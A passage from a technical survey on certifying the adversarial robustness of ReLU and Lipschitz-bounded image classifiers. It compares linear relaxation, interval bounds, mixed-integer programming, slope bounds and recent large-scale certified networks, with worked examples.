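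Alexandr and colleagues compute the exact distance to the decision boundary for networks whose activation function is a power, $t^d$, instead of a ReLU. Each class score is then a single polynomial, so there are no regions to search. The nearest point on the decision boundary solves a system of polynomial equations. To find it, they start from a similar system with known solutions, gradually deform it into the desired one, and track every solution. The distance from the input to the nearest real solution is the robust radius. The amount of computation depends on the number of complex solutions, which they compute for several architectures as a measure of how hard a network is to verify. In a ReLU network, by contrast, each piece of the decision boundary is flat, so finding the nearest point on one piece is easy, but the number of pieces makes the search hard.

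## Certificates that allow activation boundaries inside the ball

Region search examines the activation patterns in a ball one at a time. Other certificates bound the class scores over the whole ball without listing the patterns. They remain valid when units switch inside the ball, so the nearest activation boundary does not limit the certified radius.

### Linear relaxation

The open ball of radius $d_B$ around $x$ lies in $Q(x)$, so every unit keeps its state there. In any larger ball, some unit is unstable. At a nearest point of the region's boundary, at least one unit switches. If we choose such a unit in the earliest possible layer, all units in the layers before it keep their states near that point. Its input therefore follows the same affine formula on both sides of the hyperplane and changes sign across it. The region distance is thus the largest radius at which no unit is unstable.

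Linear relaxation handles larger balls by enclosing each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose the input $t$ of a unit stays between $l$ and $u$. If $u\le0$, the output is 0 throughout, and if $l\ge0$, it is $t$. If $l<0<u$, then for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1

$$\alpha t\ \le\ \sigma(t)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(t-l)}{u-l}.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval, and the lower line passes through the bend at zero with slope $\alpha$. Wong and Kolter's method uses $\alpha=u/(u-l)$, which makes the lines parallel. For ReLU networks this is the same algorithm as FastLin, as Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019) note in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*. CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), sets $\alpha$ to 0 or 1,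 whichever gives the tighter enclosure.

The method works through the layers in order. To bound the input to a unit, it replaces the earlier ReLUs with their lines, one layer at a time, until only a linear function of the network's input remains. Hölder's inequality gives the minimum and maximum of that function over the ball, which become $l$ and $u$ for the unit. At the end, the same substitution gives a linear lower bound on the lead of the current class over each rival. If all these bounds are positive throughout the ball, the class cannot change there.

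An induction over the layers shows that such a method always certifies at least $\min\{d_B,d_D\}$. Let $\epsilon<d_B$. In the first layer, the input to unit $j$ is an affine function of the network's input, and its exact range over the ball is

$$f_j(x)\pm\epsilon\,\|V_j\|_q.$$

Since $\epsilon<d_B\le|f_j(x)|/\|V_j\|_q$, this range lies on one side of zero and the method classifies the unit as stable. Suppose it has classified every unit in the first $l-1$ layers as stable. It then replaces each of these ReLUs with 0 or the identity, without error. For a unit in layer $l$, substitution gives $\langle V_j^{(l)},z\rangle+a_j^{(l)}$ as both the upper and the lower bound, so its range has the same form and again lies on one side of zero.

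After the last hidden layer, the substitution gives the local affine map. The lower bound on each lead is the lead at $x$ minus $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of its slope. This bound is positive for every rival exactly when $\epsilon<d_D$, so the method certifies every radius below $\min\{d_B,d_D\}$.

The proof assumes that inputs can lie anywhere in $\mathbb{R}^d$. If only the two distances are computed using the limits on pixel values, they can give the larger certified radius. The proof also doesn't establish the size of the gain beyond $d_B$, which ranged from nothing to a factor of three in the MMR networks of Croce and colleagues.

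For the two-unit network $g(x)=\sigma(x_1)+\sigma(x_2)-1$ at $(2,0.5)$, the two distances certified 0.5 in the 2-norm. In a slightly larger ball only the second unit is unstable, so $g\ge x_1+\alpha x_2-1$. The zero line of this bound is at distance

$$\frac{1+\alpha/2}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

from the input. CROWN's choice here is $\alpha=1$, which certifies 1.061. Wong and Kolter's $\alpha$ depends on $\epsilon$, and the largest radius it certifies is 1.103. The best value is $\alpha=1/2$, which gives 1.118, the exact robust radius. The choice of the lower line matters enough that some later verifiers optimize it for each input. The α in the name of α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes.

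### Why plain intervals can do worse

Interval bounds are cheaper because they never substitute back to the input. They pass on only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. In the form that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, the lower bound for a unit with weights $w_k$ and bias $b$ is

$$\sum_{w_k\ge0}w_k\,l_k+\sum_{w_k<0}w_k\,u_k+b,$$

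where $l_k$ and $u_k$ bound the outputs of the previous layer. The upper bound swaps $l_k$ and $u_k$.

For $\infty$-norm balls these bounds are exact in the first layer, because the pixels can vary independently. In later layers, the formula may combine hidden-unit outputs that never occur together, because it lets them vary independently even though they depend on the same pixels.

For example, let a network with one input have a lead of $\sigma(x+2)-\sigma(x+1)-0.5$ for the current class, and take $x=0$. Both units are on near this input, so the lead is constant at 0.5 and $d_D$ is infinite. The nearest activation boundary is at $-1$, so the two distances certify a radius of 1. Interval bounds subtract the largest value of the second unit, $1+\epsilon$, from the smallest value of the first, $2-\epsilon$. This gives a lower bound of $0.5-2\epsilon$ on the lead, which certifies a radius of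 only 0.25. Linear relaxation certifies the exact radius, 1.5, since the lead reaches zero at $-1.5$.

Interval bounds are therefore usually loose on networks that were not trained for them. Training can keep the intervals narrow, which is why methods such as CURE can build on interval bounds.

### Polyhedral envelopes

In their basic form, the linear methods return yes or no for one value of $\epsilon$. If the linear bound is negative anywhere in the ball, they certify nothing, even though the bound may be positive in most of the ball. Liu and colleagues use the same bound to certify a smaller ball.

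Let $\langle U_i,z\rangle+p_i$ be the lower bound on the lead over rival $i$, valid for every $z$ in the ball of radius $\epsilon$. The inequalities $\langle U_i,z\rangle+p_i\ge0$ define a polytope, which Liu and colleagues call a polyhedral envelope. No adversarial example lies in the part of the ball inside this polytope, so

$$r(x)\ \ge\ \min\{\epsilon,\,d_y\},\qquad d_y=\min_i\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\langle U_i,x\rangle+p_i}{\|U_i\|_q}\Big\}.$$

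This certificate has the same form as the theorem for one region. The radius $\epsilon$, within which the linear bounds are valid, replaces $d_B$, and the distance $d_y$ replaces $d_D$. For $\epsilon\le d_B$, the relaxation is exact and $d_y=d_D$, so choosing $\epsilon=d_B$ gives the original certificate.

As $\epsilon$ grows, the linear bounds become looser and $d_y$ shrinks, so the best certificate is at the value where $\epsilon=d_y$. At $(0.2,-0.1)$ in the two-unit network, with Wong and Kolter's lines, a test at $\epsilon=0.5$ gives $d_y=0.558$ and certifies 0.5. A test at $\epsilon=0.6$ fails in the basic form but still certifies 0.445, the value of $d_y$ there. The best certificate is 0.528. The region theorem certifies 0.1, and the robust radius is 0.636.

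Partial certificates also speed up the search for the best $\epsilon$. In an ordinary binary search, the failed test at 0.6 shows only that the best value is below 0.6. The envelope also shows that it is at least 0.445.

Liu and colleagues turn $d_y$ into a training penalty similar to MMR's and combine it with adversarial training. Because the penalty needs only linear bounds, it also works for activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, whose networks have no linear regions. Liu and colleagues describe the region-based certificates of Croce and colleagues as trivial in practice, because the linear regions are very small even for robust models. This description is fair for networks whose training did not enlarge their regions, but too strong for the fully connected traffic-sign networks, on which the two distances did almost as well as the convex bound.

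### Unstable units as binary choices

Mixed-integer programming gives up the straight lines and keeps each ReLU exact. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* represents the output $y$ of an unstable unit with input $t$ by

$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge t,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le t-l\,(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

The constraints force $y=0$ and $t\le0$ if $a=0$, and $y=t$ and $t\ge0$ if $a=1$. If $a$ could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would describe the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the upper line of the linear relaxation.

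A stable unit needs no binary variable, so with $k$ unstable units the solver has to consider at most $2^k$ combinations instead of $2^N$. For a radius below $d_B$, no unit is unstable, and in the $\infty$-norm the problem is an ordinary linear program. At larger radii, the running time depends mainly on how many units the solver can prove stable before it begins.

To find these units, Tjeng and colleagues first compute interval bounds, which are quick to compute, and then solve linear programs only for units whose sign is still uncertain. In one test, they computed the bounds over all valid images instead of over the ball around the input. The average time to solve the main problem rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds, although the ball had not changed.

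The table shows how many units remained possibly unstable for $\infty$-norm perturbations of up to 0.1 on MNIST, averaged over the test images.

| Network | Training | Hidden units | Possibly unstable | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | Convex outer bound | 48,064 | 312 (0.6%) | 46 s |
| Small convolutional | Convex outer bound | 4,804 | 121 (2.5%) | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 (11%) | 136 s |
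| 2 layers of 200 | Adversarial | 400 | 55 (14%) | 3.7 s |
| 1 layer of 500 | Semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 (60%) | 312 s |

The network with 500 units took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one took 39 times as long as the other. These differences depend partly on unstable units and partly on how many rival classes the solver can rule out in advance. It can rule out a class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class. On average, it ruled out 6.6 classes for the faster convolutional network, 3.1 for the slower one and none for the network with 500 units.

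With so few binary variables, exact verification worked on networks far larger than those that region search could handle. For the small convolutional network trained on the convex outer bound, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each test image had an adversarial example within the ball, and found an exact robust error of 4.38%. The best earlier certificate had given an upper bound of 5.82%, and a strong attack had found adversarial examples for 4.11% of the images. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, the solver reached its time limit for only 0.31% of the images. But making that network verifiable had greatly reduced its accuracy, and it misclassified 73% of unperturbed images.

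Tjeng and colleagues suggested training networks to have more stable units. Xiao and colleagues do this with a ReLU stability loss, which discourages a unit's bounds $l$ and $u$ from having opposite signs over the ball. This penalty depends on the radius $\epsilon$ and on the method that computes the bounds, so it can also act on a stable unit whose bounds are too loose to prove it stable, whereas MMR doesn't need bounds over a ball.

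Training with MMR makes mixed-integer programming much faster, although MMR was not designed for that purpose. Croce and colleagues ran a mixed-integer solver on 1,000 MNIST images with a time limit of 120 seconds per image. For a plainly trained network, the solver took almost 2,000 minutes, or almost 120 seconds per image, so it must have run out of time on nearly every image. For networks trained with MMR, it took between 35 and 79 minutes, or about 2 to 5 seconds per image.

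### Slope bounds

A bound on the slope of the scores gives a certificate without reference to units or regions. Let $m(x)$ be the lead of the current class over one rival, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of $m$, so that $|m(z)-m(x)|\le L\|z-x\|_p$ for all $z$. The current class then keeps its lead over that rival at every point closer to $x$ than $m(x)/L$. With several rivals, the certified radius is the smallest of these ratios. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) uses a smooth version of this minimum as a training target, just as MMR uses the two distances.

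The ratio resembles $d_D$ but uses the steepest slope anywhere instead of the local slope, so it is valid at any distance. At $(2,0)$ in the two-unit network, the region theorem certifies nothing. The lead there is 1 and $L=\sqrt2$, so the slope bound certifies a radius of $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$, compared with a robust radius of 1.

Once $L$ is known, a certificate requires one evaluation of the network. A large lead alone does not guarantee robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. In a standard network, the lead fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. In a network built to have a small Lipschitz constant, the lead fell slowly and the certified radius was about 0.24.

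A small enough $L$ is hard to find. The simplest estimate multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers, which for the 2-norm are the largest singular values of their weight matrices. This product can be far too large. Wurm's network $\sigma(t)-\sigma(-t)=t$ has slope 1 everywhere, but its two weight matrices each have the singular value $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2 and the certificate is half as large as it would be with $L=1$. Fazlyab and colleagues prove that their method of estimating $L$ is better than the product. They report that semidefinite programs give more accurate values but are restricted to small networks.

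The alternative is to build the network so that the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants is an accurate bound on the network's own constant. Orthogonal weight matrices preserve the length of every vector, so each has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. A ReLU still weakens the signal whenever it switches a unit off, so many of these networks use activations such as MinMax, which sorts pairs of values and keeps them all.

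### Combining a slope bound with the region distance

The slope bound assumes the steepest possible slope everywhere, even inside $Q(x)$, where we know the exact slope. Using the exact slope inside $Q(x)$ and the bound outside it gives a larger certificate. Take one rival class, and let $s$ now be the dual norm of the local slope of the lead, so that $m(x)=s\,d_D$. Suppose $d_B<d_D$, and consider a perturbation $\delta$ of length $t>d_B$.

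Move from $x$ in a straight line towards $x+\delta$. Over the first stretch, of length $d_B$, the path stays in $Q(x)$ and the lead falls by at most $s\,d_B$. Over the remaining stretch, of length $t-d_B$, it falls by at most $L(t-d_B)$. Hence

$$m(x+\delta)\ \ge\ s\,d_D-s\,d_B-L\,(t-d_B).$$

The right-hand side is positive as long as $t$ is smaller than $d_B+(d_D-d_B)\,s/L$. Therefore

$$r(x)\ \ge\ d_B+(d_D-d_B)\,\frac{s}{L}.$$

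If there are several rival classes, we compute this bound for each and take the smallest. If the local slope is zero, $d_D$ is infinite and the bound becomes $d_B+m(x)/L$.

At $(0.2,-0.1)$ the lead is 0.8, with $d_B=0.1$, $d_D=0.8$, $s=1$ and $L=\sqrt2$. The slope bound alone gives $0.8/\sqrt2\approx0.566$, and the combined bound gives $0.1+0.7/\sqrt2\approx0.595$. The table compares the certificates at three inputs of the two-unit network. The linear relaxation uses Wong and Kolter's lines.

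| Input | Two distances | Linear relaxation | Slope bound | Combined bound | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,\,0.5)$ | 0.5 | 1.103 | 1.061 | 1.061 | 1.118 |
| $(0.2,\,-0.1)$ | 0.1 | 0.528 | 0.566 | 0.595 | 0.636 |
| $(-1,\,-1)$ | 1 | 1.586 | 0.707 | 1.707 | 2 |

Linear relaxation is best at the first input, and the combined bound is best at the other two. The slope bounds look better on this small network than they usually would, because the product of its layers' constants is exactly $\sqrt2$, the true maximum slope.

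The combined bound exceeds $m(x)/L$ by $d_B\,(1-s/L)$, so the gain is at most $d_B$. In an ordinary network with a median region distance of 0.0006, the gain is negligible, and computing $d_B$ takes far longer than computing the slope bound. The combination is worthwhile only if training has made the regions large. The slope-guided version of GeoCert uses the same reasoning at every face it reaches.

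### Does piecewise linearity itself limit certification?

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, argues that some of the looseness of fast certificates comes from piecewise linearity and would remain even if we knew the exact Lipschitz constant. For example, the decision boundary $\max(x_1,x_2)=0$ has a right-angled corner at the origin. Outside the corner, the points at Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ from this boundary form a quarter circle. The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has Lipschitz constant 1, so the slope bound certifies points at radius $\epsilon$ where the function's absolute value is at least $\epsilon$. The edge of this certified set has a corner where the quarter circle should be. The point $(0.9\epsilon,0.9\epsilon)$ is $1.27\epsilon$ from the decision boundary, but the slope bound does not certify it at radius $\epsilon$.

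The argument covers every method whose certified region has a piecewise linear boundary whenever the network is piecewise linear. Leino calls these methods piecewise-linear limited. He calls a method complete on a family of networks if, for every decision boundary the family can produce, some network in the family has that boundary and the method certifies all of its robust points. He proves that no piecewise-linear limited method is complete on piecewise linear networks, because a piecewise linear curve cannot match a circular arc.

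A companion theorem shows that slope bounds can be exact if the scores may be any Lipschitz functions. We can set the score of the predicted class to the distance from the decision boundary and all other scores to zero. Every lead then has Lipschitz constant 1, and the slope bound equals the robust radius everywhere. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to approach this ideal, called signed distance classifiers.

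The gap can grow quickly with dimension. Leino considers a corner where $d$ perpendicular half-spaces meet. In the cube of width $\epsilon$ opposite the corner, no point gets a certificate, but only the points within $\epsilon$ of the corner lack robustness. They make up a fraction

$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\cdot\frac{1}{2^d}$$

of the cube, where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. This is 79% for $d=2$ but only 0.25% for $d=10$. In ten dimensions, then, almost all the uncertified points in the cube are robust, and some are more than three times as far from the boundary as required.

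The region certificate is piecewise-linear limited too. Its certified sets are the activation regions, cut by any decision hyperplane and shrunk by $\epsilon$ on every side. Leino points out that it also cannot certify any point close to an activation boundary, and a network needs such boundaries to be non-linear. The combined bound is also piecewise linear within each region, so the theorem applies to it as well.

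For linear relaxation, Leino says only that the structure of the computation suggests the same limit. The two-unit network is a counterexample in the 2-norm. For an input $(a,b)$ of class B at which both units are unstable, write $A=a+\epsilon$ and $B=b+\epsilon$ for the upper bounds on their inputs. Wong and Kolter's lines certify the input when

$$A+B+\sqrt{A^2+B^2}<2.$$

The edge of this set is part of the hyperbola $(2-A)(2-B)=2$. It is curved because the slopes of the enclosing lines change with the input. The certificate is still incomplete, for a reason other than piecewise linearity.

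The result is also limited to the Euclidean norm. The argument does not apply in the 1-norm or the $\infty$-norm, where balls have flat faces, so the points at a fixed distance from a piecewise linear boundary form a piecewise linear surface. Completeness here means certifying every robust point in the input space, while in practice only points near the data matter. A piecewise linear function with enough pieces can also approximate a curve as closely as we like. Leino accepts this but argues that the main drawback is the extra capacity required.

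To estimate how many more hidden units certification requires, he generated two-dimensional data that curve around a right-angled corner at exactly the required distance. A network with two hidden units can represent an optimal boundary for these data but cannot certify all the points. He trained networks with 2, 20 and 200 hidden units, and only the largest certified nearly all the points. He cautions against extrapolating this 100-fold increase in hidden units to real tasks.

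In two dimensions, the factor probably results more from training than from necessity. Replacing $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with the maximum of five linear functions $\langle w_i,x\rangle$, where the $w_i$ are unit vectors at angles of 0°, 22.5°, 45°, 67.5° and 90°, leaves the decision boundary and the Lipschitz constant unchanged. The slope bound then certifies every point farther than $1.02\epsilon$ from the boundary. The argument is strongest in high dimensions, where a sharp corner needs very many such directions.

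Leino proposes smooth activation functions as a remedy. He also notes that training encourages rounded corners only near training points, so certificates may generalize worse to new inputs than predictions do. Brau and colleagues cite a theoretical result that partly addresses the concern about piecewise linearity. Residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate any scalar function with that constant on a bounded closed set, although the network needed may be large or hard to train.

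### Certification in 2025 and 2026

Slope bounds now work on much larger networks than they did when Leino wrote. Deterministic 2-norm certificates on CIFAR-10 had then stayed at around 60% certified accuracy, while ordinary networks exceeded 95% accuracy. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that most earlier Lipschitz-based systems had at most 32 million parameters, and that gains levelled off quickly as networks grew. Its own networks have one to two billion parameters. The paper reports that their certified accuracy on ImageNet at a 2-norm radius of 1 is up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz-based models, and that performance kept improving with model size.

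Two changes made this scale possible. Earlier methods trained unconstrained parameters and converted them to orthogonal matrices at every step, which is slow. Hu and colleagues update the orthogonal matrices directly, multiplying each one by another matrix that is very nearly orthogonal. They remove the accumulated error once per pass through the data. Each update adds at most five matrix multiplications.

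They also replace convolutions, which are hard to keep orthogonal, with shifts of some features to neighbouring positions. They prove that a single-channel convolution whose input wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the input and may flip its sign.

LipNeXt's results do not show whether smooth activations would help. Its activation function is based on the absolute value, which is piecewise linear, but it pools features with a Euclidean norm, which is not piecewise linear. Its performance improves steadily with size, which is consistent with Leino's view that extra capacity can compensate for corners, but better optimization or a better architecture could also explain the gains.

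More training data also raises certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Errors in the programs that compute the certificates can also make them wrong. A common method estimates the largest singular value from below, so stopping it early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable errors in one widely used implementation. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. Brau and colleagues add that because LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, its guarantee depends on rounding throughout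 training as well as in the final calculation.

Complete verifiers still face an exponential worst case. Modern ones combine linear relaxation with a search over unstable units. If the relaxation fails, the verifier picks an unstable unit and splits the problem into two cases, with the unit on or off. The linear bounds are tighter in each case, and a single successful bound can settle all the activation patterns in that case, which region search would have to visit separately. β-CROWN adds the conditions for each split to the linear bounds.

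Network size alone is a poor guide to what these verifiers can handle, since Tjeng and colleagues had already verified a network with over 100,000 units when training kept most of them stable. Some recent exact methods work at a much smaller scale. Li and colleagues designed theirs for special-purpose optimization hardware and test it on an MNIST network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. They report using half as many binary variables as an encoding with one for each linear piece of the activation. For a ReLU, this means one variable instead of two, the same number Tjeng and colleagues needed.

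Certificates can be combined. Each is a lower bound on the same radius, so the largest is valid, and an input is certified as soon as one method succeeds. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) run a fast linear method first, then a slower semidefinite method only on the inputs the first fails to certify. On an MNIST network, the slow method alone certified 22% of inputs in 156 minutes, while the combination certified 36% in 72 minutes. The attainable maximum was 48%. The slow method often failed to finish, so part of the gain comes from inputs it should have certified on its own.

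None of these recent methods uses the region distance as its certificate. Brau and colleagues list adversarial training, formal verification, randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks as the main strategies for robustness, but no method based on activation regions. Leino had already judged that Lipschitz-based training outperforms methods that enlarge linear regions. The margin distance has remained more relevant, since certificates based on slope bounds divide the same lead by a slope that holds everywhere. The region distance is still relevant mainly to exact verification, which has to account for unstable units, because it is the radius at which the first of them appears.
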